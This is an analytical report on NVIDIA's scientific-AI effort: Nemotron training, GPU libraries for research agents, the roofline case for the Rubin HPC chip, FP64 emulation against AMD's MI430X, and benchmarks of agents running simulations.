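Here rᵢ is the score of one attempt and r̄ is the average score. If four attempts score 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. Training makes answers like the first two more likely and answers like the last two less likely. People don't have to grade the reasoning, so the method can run through thousands of questions quickly.

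If all four attempts score zero, every advantage is also zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This may happen most of the time when a model is new to a hard task. NVIDIA's recipe therefore has an optional first stage, in which a stronger model such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes worked solutions and Nemotron learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that gets some answers right.

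NVIDIA measures improvement by molecular similarity, so a wrong prediction can earn partial credit if it is close to the right answer. A standard way to calculate similarity is to divide the number of structural features the two molecules share by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 45 and they share 35, the similarity is 35/50, or 0.7. Partial credit helps the model learn early on, but it can be too generous, because a predicted product with an oxygen atom attached in the wrong place may closely resemble the right one and behave quite differently in the body.

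According to the tutorial's AI-written summary, imitation training improved accuracy by 12% and reinforcement learning improved it by a further 17%. The summary doesn't give the starting accuracy or specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If the model started at 40%, relative gains would bring it to about 52%, while percentage-point gains would bring it to 69%.

The recipe works best where a program can check the answer. Much of an agent's work is harder to score, such as deciding whether an odd result deserves another simulation. Edison Scientific, the company behind an AI research system called Kosmos, is trying to use the same NVIDIA software to train models on longer tasks. Edison's *accelerating science at scale* describes a training environment where an agent can run code, see the output and continue. Edison reports that its training data improved a model's benchmark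 performance in pilot experiments.

### Lila Sciences' quantum-dot recipes

One result from the launch comes from Lila Sciences, which trained Nemotron to design recipes for quantum dots. These are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across, and their size determines the colour of light they give off. A recipe specifies details such as the ingredients, temperature and reaction time.

24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026), an investor site's summary of NVIDIA's press release, reports that Lila's model reached 61% accuracy, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and cost far less to run. The summary names no other comparison model and doesn't give GPT-6 Astra's score, the number of recipes or how accuracy was judged. "Accurate" could mean that a recipe matched one in Lila's records, or that someone made the dots and they had the right colour. The second would be much stronger evidence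 that the model helps with discovery.

Lila Sciences can also train models on data from its own automated biology, chemistry and materials laboratories, an advantage few other laboratories share. In June, it wrote that it was post-training the earlier Nemotron 3 models on this data. If it trained the quantum-dot model the same way, part of the lead over GPT-6 Astra probably comes from private data. A score for Nemotron before Lila's training would show how much the training added, and a score for another open model trained on the same data would show how much Nemotron itself contributed.

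### GPU libraries as tools for an agent

An agent can use a software library, a set of ready-made routines, by writing a program that calls it, as a scientist would. NVIDIA describes two projects that use the Python libraries CuPy and cuPyNumeric. One processes images of the southern sky from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, and the other analyses X-ray data from a laser in California. Both aim to give researchers feedback while they can still adjust the experiment. A language model that can write Python could, in principle, use the same libraries.

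NVIDIA also offers more restricted ways for agents to use models and software, which leave the agent less to work out for itself. A NIM microservice packages a model or program with everything it needs to run, and the agent sends it a request over a network. A skill adds documentation for the agent, including what a tool is for and which inputs it requires.

NVIDIA gives much more detail for some of the speed-ups it claims for these tools than for others. The figures below come from NVIDIA's June software announcement, its post on Claude Science and its black-hole tutorial, and from Deutscher.

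| Tool and task | Claimed gain | Baseline | Hardware | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuPhoton, loading and reading telescope images | 14,900 times | Not given | GB200 NVL72 systems | Rubin Observatory images, amount not given |
| cuPhoton, signal processing and analysis | Up to 8,400 times | Not given | 32 Grace Blackwell superchips | Amount not given |
| cuPhoton.xBeam, combining telescope signals | 460 times | 8.89 hours on x86 CPU hardware | 64 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 | 10 terabytes |
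| cuPhoton.xBeam, black-hole data analysis | A month to eight minutes | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| ALCHEMI, screening materials at Lila | 50 times | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| ALCHEMI, VASP geometry optimisation | 3 times | Not given | One GPU running several calculations | Not given |
| RAPIDS-singlecell, sorting cells into groups | 52 minutes to 25 seconds | Hardware not given | Not given | 1.3 million cells |
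| nvMolKit, comparing molecules and building 3D shapes | Up to 3,000 times | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Only the 460-fold figure comes with the baseline's running time, the new hardware and the size of the dataset. For most of the others, a buyer can't tell whether the comparison was with one CPU core or a whole cluster, or how much of the gain came from better code.

### BioNeMo and Claude Science

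The BioNeMo Agent Toolkit packages NVIDIA's life-sciences software as skills. NVIDIA launched it in June with nearly 50 partners, including the drug company Eli Lilly. It works with any language model or harness. Products that use it include Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers.

According to NVIDIA, a scientist describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude Science divides it among agents set up for fields such as genomics. The toolkit helps each agent choose a program, prepare valid inputs and run it on NVIDIA hardware. The scientist can then inspect the results. In NVIDIA's example, someone starts with a known cancer-causing mutation and asks for possible inhibitors. The agents can use models such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict the structures of biological molecules, to help sort the candidates.

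Powell argues in Buntz's report that general-purpose models need this help because they don't know the five to seven specialised tasks needed to design a binder, a molecule that attaches to a chosen target. The toolkit may supply only part of this knowledge, since Claude Science's own agents already know established workflows in their fields. Agents can also get scientific tools through plugins, which Boltz, the group behind Boltz-2, offers for Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Boltz told Buntz's publication and others at a launch event that most of its scientists now use its models through coding agents.

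NVIDIA writes that an agent "can only work as fast as those tools run". In the cell-sorting example, that could matter if a biologist wants to sort the same 1.3 million cells under ten different settings. At 52 minutes each, the ten runs take more than eight and a half hours. At 25 seconds each, they take about four minutes, so an agent could try all ten settings before it replies.

When Buntz asked what would persuade sceptics, Powell named four measures: more completed tasks, fewer failed tool calls, less work to connect the software and quicker progress from data to a shortlist. NVIDIA's post on Claude Science includes none of these. Its figures are running times for individual tools, and even a 100-fold speedup doesn't show that the agent will choose the tool at the right moment.

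Deutscher mentions another new biology library, cuSpa, which NVIDIA is releasing as open source. It speeds up calculations on cell polygons. Image software often represents each cell's outline as a polygon, a list of corner points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. The cell's area then follows from the corners:

A = ½ |Σ (xᵢyᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁yᵢ)|

The last corner of a cell's outline connects back to the first. Processing one cell takes almost no time, but a tissue image may contain millions, and a researcher may also want to know which cells touch. A GPU suits this work because it can process many cells at once. Deutscher gives no speed-up figure for cuSpa.

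### ALCHEMI for chemistry and materials

ALCHEMI covers the screening and simulation steps of a materials campaign. One of its microservices performs geometry relaxation, which finds a stable arrangement of a material's atoms. The program calculates the energy E of a starting arrangement and the force on each atom:

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the position of atom i. The force points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. The program moves the atoms a little, recalculates the forces and repeats until they are close to zero. A second microservice simulates how atoms move over time. NVIDIA says the two can handle millions of molecules and materials at once.

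Calculating the energy takes the most computation. ALCHEMI's toolkit helps researchers train machine-learning interatomic potentials, which are surrogate models that estimate the energy from the atoms' positions. NVIDIA doesn't specify which method Lila used before its 50-fold gain in screening speed. If the old method used full quantum calculations and the new one used a surrogate, some of the gain came from accepting an approximation.

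Lila then used VASP, a widely used quantum simulation program, to calculate the magnetic properties of the shortlist. ALCHEMI sped up this step by only 30%. Gains in successive steps don't multiply, although NVIDIA writes that they "compound". Suppose screening and the magnetic calculations each took 50 hours. A 50-fold gain cuts screening to one hour. If the 30% refers to time saved, the magnetic calculations still take 35 hours. The total falls from 100 hours to 36, a speed-up of a little under threefold. Most of the remaining time goes to accurate simulation, the kind of work NVIDIA wants Rubin HPC to speed up.

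The threefold gain for VASP geometry optimisation is also limited to throughput, because NVIDIA gets it by running several calculations on one GPU at the same time, which makes better use of the chip. If a calculation takes 30 minutes when it has the GPU to itself, two finish per hour. With three times the throughput, six finish per hour, but each still takes at least 30 minutes. An agent with hundreds of candidates to test would benefit, but one that needs a single answer before it can choose the next run would wait just as long.

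### DAQIRI for instrument data

DAQIRI, the library used in CERN's A-GHOST project, moves measurements from an instrument into GPU memory without first saving them to disk. NVIDIA's *Enabling Real-Time AI for Scientific Instruments with GPU-Native Data Acquisition* (2026) describes a newer use with an electron microscope at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

The microscope sends electrons through a sample and measures how much energy they lose, which helps scientists identify the elements present and how they bond. Because some signals are strong and others very faint, researchers usually record them in two rapid exposures with different settings, then align and combine the results. Berkeley's new camera captures the strong and faint signals together, which simplifies the microscope but produces more than 500 gigabits (over 62 gigabytes) of data per second. Ten minutes of recording would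 fill about 37 terabytes.

DAQIRI receives the data in small packets, and GPU software assembles them into frames, corrects them and reduces them to energy spectra during the experiment. Packets can arrive out of order, so the latest release lets recent NVIDIA network cards reorder them. NVIDIA reports a delay of two to four microseconds between sending and receiving data in one mode. A language model is too slow to benefit from such a short delay, as at ATLAS.

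The article also reports that the camera's data stream is over 500 times faster than a conventional one. This figure describes how much data the camera produces, not how quickly scientists can analyze it with the software.

### cuPhoton for telescope data

NVIDIA developed cuPhoton with researchers at Princeton University. It is reference code, a working example that scientists can adapt, for data from telescopes, X-rays and laser experiments. The claimed 14,900-fold speedup applies to loading and reading images in FITS, the standard astronomical file format, and this is a small part of studying a galaxy. In its June announcement, NVIDIA refers in general to work that once took hours or days on CPUs, but does not name a CPU system for this test.

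Deutscher describes cuPhoton.xLens, a new part of the family, as a library for simulating the plasma in fusion reactors. This may be a mistake, because NVIDIA's June description of cuPhoton covers the analysis of images and other measurements and mentions neither fusion nor plasma simulation.

The other new part, cuPhoton.xBeam, works on recordings from the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of 13 radio observatories that makes images of black holes. NVIDIA (2026) explains the method, which is called correlation. The software corrects for the different times at which a signal reaches each station, splits each recording into frequencies and compares every pair of stations:

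V₁₂(ν) = average of X₁(ν) × X₂*(ν)

X₁ and X₂ are the two stations' signals at frequency ν, and the star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of a signal's phase. Random noise at one station is unrelated to noise at the other, so it tends to average out and leave the signal the stations share. With 13 stations, there are 78 pairs to compare. An agent can manage the process by reading the recordings' metadata, writing the job files and monitoring the runs.

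In NVIDIA's test, 64 GPUs correlated 10 terabytes of data in 70 seconds, about 460 times faster than the CPU run, which took 8.89 hours. If that run used a single processor, each GPU did the work of about seven processors, which is still a large gain but much smaller than 460. The 10 terabytes are also a small sample. Each of the 13 stations can record up to 64 gigabits per second, so together they could produce 10 terabytes in about a minute and a half.

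The speedup in the test is too small to account for the claim in Deutscher's report that xBeam cuts a month of work to eight minutes. In a month, the CPU would process about 810 terabytes, which the 64 GPUs would process in about an hour and a half. A reduction to eight minutes would require either a slower baseline or roughly 750 GPUs, if speed kept rising in proportion to their number. The month might also include work other than correlation. Astronomers still have to calibrate the results and reconstruct an image from them, and NVIDIA's tutorial covers neither step.

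## What the Rubin HPC chip is meant to speed up

Better software can use more of a GPU's memory bandwidth, but it can't raise the maximum. Although NVIDIA hasn't published Rubin HPC's memory bandwidth, its figures for the current Rubin GPU are enough to work out which programs are limited by bandwidth and what a new chip would have to change.

### The roofline model

Engineers often estimate a program's top speed with the roofline model. A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory and calculate with them, and the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

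attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move to or from its memory each second. Operations per byte is the number of additions and multiplications a program performs for each byte it moves.

NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU's peak bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced racks with up to 144 GPUs and 5 petaflops of native FP64 performance, meaning performance from circuits built for 64-bit numbers. That is about 35 teraflops, or 35 trillion operations per second, per GPU. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, gives about 33 teraflops. The two figures agree if NVIDIA rounded 4.75 petaflops up to 5.

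This GPU can perform about 1.6 FP64 operations (35/22) in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. A program that performs fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, so its speed depends on bandwidth alone.

Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector falls well below that line. Many simulations do this thousands of times to solve equations that link each grid cell to its neighbours. With a million cells, the matrix has a million columns, but each row may hold only seven non-zero entries. The program stores just those entries, each as an 8-byte value and a 4-byte column number. For every entry, it looks up the matching element of the vector, multiplies the two and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations for 12 bytes:

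22 TB/s × 2/12 = 3.7 teraflops

This is about a tenth of the GPU's FP64 rate, so the arithmetic units have nothing to do roughly nine-tenths of the time.

The calculation ignores that real programs don't quite reach peak bandwidth and also have to write the results and keep track of where each row ends. Its most generous assumption is that the whole vector is already in the chip's cache, a small, fast memory next to the cores. If the vector doesn't fit, the GPU has to fetch elements from main memory, typically in blocks of 32 bytes even when the program needs only eight. In the worst case, the GPU then has to move 44 bytes for each matrix entry, and the limit drops to 1 teraflop, about 3% of the peak. Most real matrices fall between these two cases because nearby rows often use the same elements.

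### Stencils, sorting and reductions

NVIDIA names three other routines that Rubin HPC should speed up, and the same method works for two of them.

A simple stencil for heat flow multiplies a cell's temperature by one constant, multiplies the sum of its six neighbours' temperatures by another, and adds the two products, which takes eight operations per cell. If the cache works well, the GPU reads and writes each cell once, moving 16 bytes. That is 0.5 operations per byte, which limits the GPU to 11 teraflops. Matsuoka also uses 0.5 for a stencil of this shape.

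A reduction such as summing a long list does one addition per 8-byte number, so it can't exceed 2.8 teraflops. Sorting involves hardly any arithmetic, so teraflops are a poor measure of it. A radix sort that handles 64-bit numbers eight bits at a time reads and rewrites the list eight times, so its running time depends mostly on how fast the chip moves data.

Dense matrix multiplication, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations, while the inputs and result occupy only 24 megabytes. At 83 operations per byte, the memory could supply data fast enough for 1,800 teraflops, but the arithmetic units can manage only 35.

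NVIDIA's account of idle cores therefore fits the Rubin GPU, at least for codes built on stencils and sparse matrices, but it doesn't fit every NVIDIA chip. Matsuoka points out that the B300, or Blackwell Ultra, has 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth but only about 1.3 teraflops of native FP64. Its memory could supply enough data to run the heat-flow stencil at 4 teraflops, so the arithmetic units limit the speed. The earlier B200 had about 40 teraflops of FP64, most of which NVIDIA gave up in the B300 in favour of the very low-precision arithmetic that AI models use.

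### Sparse data acceleration

NVIDIA calls the feature that should keep the cores busy "sparse data acceleration". Peddie describes it as hardware that speeds up access to scattered data. The name is confusing because "sparsity" already means something else in NVIDIA's AI chips.

In AI, sparsity usually means skipping multiplications by zero. The current Rubin GPU can use a pattern called 2:4, which keeps at most two values in every group of four. From the group (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.6), it might keep 0.9 and 0.6 and record their positions. NVIDIA uses this to compress the scores a language model uses to weigh earlier words. The small value of 0.1 is lost, but a language model can usually tolerate the loss. The pattern is also regular, so the amount of data is always predictable.

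Discarding entries like this in a simulation would change the physics. Simulations also store only the nonzero entries, so there are no zeros to skip. These entries are hard to process because they refer to distant places in memory. If a row has entries in columns 12, 4,051 and 870,233, the GPU must fetch three elements of the vector from three unrelated addresses.

NVIDIA hasn't explained how its hardware will help. It might fetch smaller blocks, or read the column numbers ahead of time and gather the values before the cores need them. Suppose the chip could fetch only the 8 bytes it needs instead of 32. In the worst case above, each matrix entry would then require fetching 20 bytes instead of 44, and the limit would rise from 1 teraflop to 2.2 at the same bandwidth. If the vector already fits in the cache, the feature would help little, because the program wastes few bytes.

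The benefit would probably vary a good deal across the routines on NVIDIA's list. Sparse matrices and sorting involve many scattered memory addresses, whereas a plain sum reads its list from start to finish and a stencil on a regular grid follows a predictable pattern. Stencil-like calculations on an irregular mesh, such as one wrapped around an aircraft wing, would benefit more than those on a regular grid because each cell needs its own list of neighbours.

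### What more than 50,000 cores would change

Rubin HPC will have at least 74% more CUDA cores than the current Rubin GPU. The table uses the roofline model to calculate upper limits on speed, in teraflops, for two hypothetical versions of the current GPU, one with 74% more FP64 throughput and one with 74% more memory bandwidth, each otherwise unchanged.

| Calculation | Operations per byte | Rubin GPU | More arithmetic only | More bandwidth only |
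|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing a list | 0.125 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 0.17 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Heat-flow stencil | 0.5 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Dense matrix multiplication (1,000 × 1,000) | 83 | 35 | 61 | 35 |

Extra arithmetic capacity helps only the dense multiplication. The core count, the most prominent number in NVIDIA's announcement, is a very poor guide to performance on the memory-bound programs that the company uses to justify the chip.

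Extra cores could still help such programs indirectly. Memory takes time to return data, and a GPU hides the delay by keeping many requests open at once. If each request takes half a microsecond, the chip needs open requests for 11 megabytes of data to use its full memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. A program with scattered data may not generate enough requests. More cores could issue more of them and bring the program closer to the peak bandwidth, though they can't raise the peak.

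According to TechSpot, NVIDIA promises a "balanced design" in which data movement grows along with computing power. If NVIDIA means that literally, Rubin HPC needs at least 38 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

The physical layout could make this harder. In a chip with several dies, a core sometimes needs data from memory attached to a different die, and the request must cross the link between them. The present Rubin has two dies joined by one link. If Rubin HPC has four dies, as Kampman infers, more of the scattered requests would have to cross between dies.

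### The "3x Blackwell" claim

In the post that Lilly reproduces, NVIDIA claims "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell" but doesn't specify the workload or the Blackwell product. The product matters because the B200 and B300, both Blackwell GPUs, have the same memory bandwidth, but the B200 has about 30 times the B300's native FP64 rate.

| Possible meaning of "performance" | Blackwell | Three times Blackwell | Present Rubin GPU |
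|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 24 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Native FP64, against the B200 | 40 teraflops | 120 teraflops | 35 teraflops |
| Native FP64, against the B300 | 1.3 teraflops | 3.9 teraflops | 35 teraflops |

If the claim of a threefold speedup over Blackwell refers to memory-bound code, it is surprisingly modest. NVIDIA says the present Rubin GPU already has 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth, so the new chip would run such code less than 10% faster than the present Rubin GPU, and a laboratory would have little reason to wait until 2028 for it. A balanced design with 38 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth would be nearly five times as fast as Blackwell, and it would be odd for NVIDIA to advertise only three.

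The claim is much more impressive if it refers to native FP64 and the baseline is the B200, because Rubin HPC would then reach 120 teraflops, about three and a half times the present Rubin's rate. If the baseline is the B300, the claim would be hardly impressive at all, since the present Rubin is already far faster than the B300.

The B300 has 20,480 CUDA cores, so 50,000 is about 2.4 times as many, and each core would have to do about 23% more work for a threefold gain. With 57,344 cores, the total for four of Rubin's present dies, the ratio is 2.8 and each core would need to do only 7% more. A threefold gain is therefore about what one would expect for a program that depends on ordinary arithmetic and scales well with the number of cores, but it could equally be an average over several simulation codes. A comparison with the present Rubin GPU would be much more useful to buyers.

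### NVLink 7 and the four-GPU node

Large simulations don't fit on one GPU, so they run on several that have to exchange data. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, carries this data within a group of GPUs. Rubin HPC will use seventh-generation NVLink.

Press reports disagree about NVLink's speed. Lilly gives 3 terabytes per second per GPU for the sixth generation. *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026), a Russian trade report from ServerNews, gives 3.6 terabytes per second for the seventh, based on earlier reports. NVIDIA itself gives 3.6 terabytes per second for the sixth generation and has given no figure for the seventh. The 3.6 figure counts traffic in both directions, so a GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second, about a twelfth of what it can exchange with its own memory.

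Whether that is enough depends on how much data the GPUs must exchange. If each GPU handles a block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, a stencil calculation requires it to send its neighbours only the outer layer, about 48 megabytes, which takes 27 microseconds. Reading and writing the whole block in its own memory takes about 730 microseconds, so the exchange adds little time.

A three-dimensional Fourier transform, common in turbulence and materials codes, requires far more communication between GPUs than the stencil does. If four GPUs share the work, each has to send about three-quarters of its data to the others. With a billion complex numbers per GPU, sending those 12 gigabytes takes 6.7 milliseconds, about nine times as long as reading the block from memory once. A faster NVLink would noticeably speed up these codes but would barely help the stencil.

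According to ServerNews, each Rubin HPC node will combine four GPUs with two Vera CPUs. NVIDIA already sells the current Rubin GPU in this arrangement as NVL4, and its 144-GPU racks would hold 36 such boards. NVIDIA hasn't announced how many Rubin HPC GPUs a single NVLink group can include. TechSpot notes that earlier roadmaps paired NVLink 7 with much larger groups. If the limit is four, a simulation on hundreds of GPUs would still depend mainly on the slower network between nodes.

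### How tensor cores can produce FP64 results

Dense matrix multiplication is the one calculation in the earlier table that more bandwidth doesn't help. NVIDIA speeds it up mainly through FP64 emulation, which gets double-precision results from tensor cores built for AI. Matsuoka gives the Rubin GPU's rate for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic as 17.5 petaflops, or 500 times its native FP64 rate. Emulation can therefore be faster than native FP64 even if each FP64 multiplication takes dozens of 8-bit ones.

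The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) traces to work by Ozaki and colleagues in 2012. As a small decimal example, suppose the hardware can multiply only single digits and the task is to calculate 27 × 36 + 45 × 18, which is one element of a matrix product.

1. **Split the numbers.** The row (27, 45) becomes tens (2, 4) and units (7, 5). The column (36, 18) becomes tens (3, 1) and units (6, 8).
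2. **Multiply the pieces.** Tens by tens gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10. Tens by units gives 2 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 44. Units by tens gives 7 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 26. Units by units gives 7 × 6 + 5 × 8 = 82.
3. **Scale and add.** 10 × 100 + 44 × 10 + 26 × 10 + 82 = 1,782, the exact answer.

If the program skips the units-by-units product to save time, it gets 1,700, which is close but wrong. The real scheme also gives up some accuracy to save time. It splits each number into binary slices instead of decimal digits, multiplies the slices on tensor cores, adds the results in higher precision, and leaves out products too small to matter.

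RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 4th ApplicationSeminar* (2025), slides from the Japanese research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, reports a test of how many slices this takes for matrices of size 5,000. Native FP64 had a maximum relative error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. Seven 8-bit integer slices needed 28 multiplications and were less accurate, with an error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Eight slices needed 36 multiplications and were more accurate than native FP64, with an error of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

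A newer version, Ozaki-II, works with remainders. In the decimal example, the program could divide every number by 11, calculate with only the remainders, and then do the same for 13 and 17. The answer's remainders are 0, 1 and 14, and the only number between 0 and 2,430 with those remainders is 1,782. This takes three small products instead of four, and the difference grows with more precise numbers.

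In November, NVIDIA added Ozaki-II to cuBLAS, its library for matrix arithmetic. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026) reports gains of 10 times for the smallest matrices tested and 23 times for the largest, compared with native FP64 on an RTX PRO 6000. The gain is larger on chips with weaker native FP64, and this card's is very weak, so these figures don't apply to Rubin. The Rubin GPU has a new 12-bit integer format that suits Ozaki-II. Matsuoka cites NVIDIA's specification of about 200 teraflops for emulated matrix multiplication on Rubin, roughly six times the native rate. His model gives a theoretical maximum of 473 teraflops, and he suspects the splitting step may account for much of the gap. If so, better software could close part of it.

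#### Accuracy when numbers differ in size

The number of slices varies by problem. The scheme lines numbers up on a common scale before it splits them, so if a row contains both 5,000,000 and 0.0003, the small value falls in the last slices or disappears. cuBLAS therefore checks the data first and chooses enough slices to match native FP64 accuracy, a method that Rodriguez, Cayrols and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) call automatic dynamic precision. When emulation wouldn't be safe or wouldn't save time, cuBLAS uses the native circuits.

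NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* reports results for complete programs. Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials code based on density functional theory, ran 1.5 times as fast on an RTX PRO 6000 with emulation on its automatic setting. When the engineers manually reduced the precision to 39 bits, it ran nearly three times as fast and its output still agreed to 12 significant digits. This shows that a real chemistry code can use emulation without losing accuracy that its users would notice. However, this was one benchmark on a card with little native FP64, so the gain on a Rubin GPU would probably be smaller.

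### AMD's objections and the MI430X

AMD criticized NVIDIA's FP64 emulation at SC26, arguing mainly that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of HPC workloads and triple memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD attacks Nvidia's FP64 emulation at SC26, touts native double-precision*).

AMD's competing MI430X GPU has a peak of 288 teraflops of native FP64, about eight times the Rubin GPU's rate. Amir (2026), in *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*, reports that AMD aims to ship the first units in early 2027, well before Rubin HPC. Peddie (2026), in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI*, gives the MI430X's other specifications and cautions that AMD's performance forecasts are based on engineering models and preliminary targets for the silicon.

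| Property | Rubin GPU | AMD MI430X |
|---|---|---|
| Native FP64 | About 35 teraflops | 288 teraflops |
| Emulated FP64 matrix multiplication | About 200 teraflops | No figure |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Roofline limit, sparse matrix times vector | 3.7 teraflops | 3.9 teraflops |
| Roofline limit, non-matrix code at 5 operations per byte | 35 teraflops | 117 teraflops |

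The last two rows apply the roofline model to the published figures, and they help to sort out the dispute.

AMD is right that emulation doesn't suit sparse matrices. A dense multiplication of size 1,000 uses the pieces of each split number 1,000 times, but a sparse matrix-vector product uses each matrix entry only once, so splitting it takes more work than it saves. Even Matsuoka, who argues that low-precision hardware can handle most scientific matrix work, concludes that these products should currently run on the native FP64 circuits. He credits NVIDIA engineers with pointing out, in a technical review, that his earlier model had left out the work of splitting. But sparse products need only a tenth of Rubin's native FP64 rate, so AMD's extra FP64 capacity doesn't speed them up either. The MI430X would be about 6% faster because of its higher bandwidth.

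The two chips may be closer on dense matrices than their native rates suggest. AMD's projected score on Linpack, the dense-matrix benchmark used to rank the TOP500 supercomputers, is about 66% of peak by Peddie's calculation, or 190 teraflops. NVIDIA's 200 teraflops is for matrix multiplication alone, and a full Linpack run would score lower.

AMD's advantage is clearest for programs that do a lot of FP64 arithmetic on each piece of data but don't arrange it as large matrix products. A combustion code, for example, might calculate dozens of reaction rates in every cell. If a code did five operations per byte, Rubin's memory could supply data for 110 teraflops, but its native circuits could perform only 35, and emulation couldn't help. The MI430X could run the same code more than three times as fast.

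It is hard to say how much scientific computing falls into this group, and AMD's own estimates have changed. In January, AMD's Malaya said that emulation would offer little benefit for 60 to 70% of HPC workloads (TechBriefly, 2026), which leaves 30 to 40% that might gain something. By November, AMD's figure for the workloads that emulation suits was under 10%. The share also depends on whether one counts programs or hours of supercomputer time. NVIDIA's developer blog, *HPC / Scientific Computing*, has posts that support both high and low estimates. One post discussed simulations that spend most of their time on dense matrices, and another, ten days later, described sparse linear systems as central to nearly every simulation.

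The memory objection has some basis, but the extra memory needed depends on the software. Matsuoka calculates that storing all the pieces of a matrix for reuse takes 2.83 times as much space as the original, close to AMD's "triple". A program can avoid this by splitting small blocks on the chip and discarding the pieces straight away. NVIDIA's 2025 article listed lower memory use among its planned improvements, so the company evidently saw memory use as a problem too.

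AMD has also questioned the accuracy of emulation. Dataconomy reports that Malaya expects it to work well for Linpack but to do poorly in materials and combustion codes, where small errors can grow quickly. Automatic precision partly addresses this by adding slices when the data require them, though each extra slice takes more time. In a white paper, AMD makes a weaker version of the argument, warning that 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would let rounding errors build up in climate models. That is true, but the Ozaki scheme is designed to avoid those errors.

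In the January exchange, before SC26, NVIDIA's representative, Ernst, maintained that emulation preserves FP64 precision and changes only how the hardware achieves it. Ernst also argued that extra teraflops are often useless because memory bandwidth limits performance, and cited High Performance Conjugate Gradient, a sparse benchmark on which CPUs often do well. The roofline figures support that argument for sparse codes but don't resolve Malaya's point about combustion. AMD hasn't rejected emulation altogether, and Malaya confirmed that the company is exploring it on the MI355X.

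### What the missing FP64 rate leaves undecided

Rubin HPC could end up on either side of this dispute. If each of its 50,000 cores matches the FP64 rate of a current Rubin core, the chip will reach about 61 teraflops. That would be plenty for sparse matrices and stencils, even if the chip had much faster memory, but the native rate of AMD's MI430X would still be nearly five times higher. To match it, NVIDIA would have to raise each core's FP64 rate by the same factor.

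Native FP64 circuits take up space on the chip. If NVIDIA makes room by removing tensor cores, combustion codes will speed up, but emulated matrix multiplication may slow down. If it keeps the tensor cores, emulation will remain the better method for dense matrices and AMD will probably keep its lead on other arithmetic-heavy codes. NVIDIA hasn't published Rubin HPC's tensor core count either, so the emulated rate is as uncertain as the native one.

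The choice matters for the agent campaigns NVIDIA uses to promote the chip. Los Alamos's search for actinium binders depends on quantum chemistry, and NVIDIA expects the gains it measured in Quantum Espresso to extend to many similar codes. Those codes rely heavily on dense matrices, so a software update can already speed them up on GPUs laboratories own. Livermore's fusion simulations calculate fluid flow on a mesh, which is closer to the work NVIDIA describes. Memory bandwidth is the figure to look for in 2028 for these simulations.

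## How well agents do scientific simulation in published tests

A faster chip runs a badly designed simulation just as quickly as a good one, so NVIDIA's argument depends on agents that can set up, run and interpret simulations correctly. Researchers published many tests of this in 2026, with results from near-perfect to near-zero. Part of the spread comes from what each test counts as success. There are three levels:

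1. The job runs. The program accepts the input and finishes.
2. The physics and numerical settings are right. The boundary conditions fit the problem, for example, and the grid is fine enough.
3. The conclusion survives an independent calculation or an experiment.

Most tests compare the agent's answer with a simulation the testers ran themselves. This tests the second level well but the third only partially, because the testers usually use the same method as the agent and can share its errors.

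### Quantum chemistry and materials

Agents do best on materials calculations. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) turns 15 recent studies into 94 tasks for codes such as VASP, Quantum Espresso and LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms. The agent writes the input for a computationally demanding simulation, analyses output that the researchers computed in advance, or runs a less demanding calculation itself. To pass a task, it must pass every check, and most calculated values must be within 10% of the researchers' own.

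OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 of the 94 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 91 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 90. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, passed 62. Running all 94 tasks cost $3.86 with the DeepSeek model and $27 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 85.

Each of these tasks covers one step of a study and comes with detailed instructions. Zhang and colleagues also combined steps into eight workflows in which the agent ran every simulation itself. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in all 24 attempts when the instructions described the method, and in 21 when they left much of it out. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22 and 18 attempts, respectively. The second condition is closer to real research, although a person had still chosen the question and already knew the answer.

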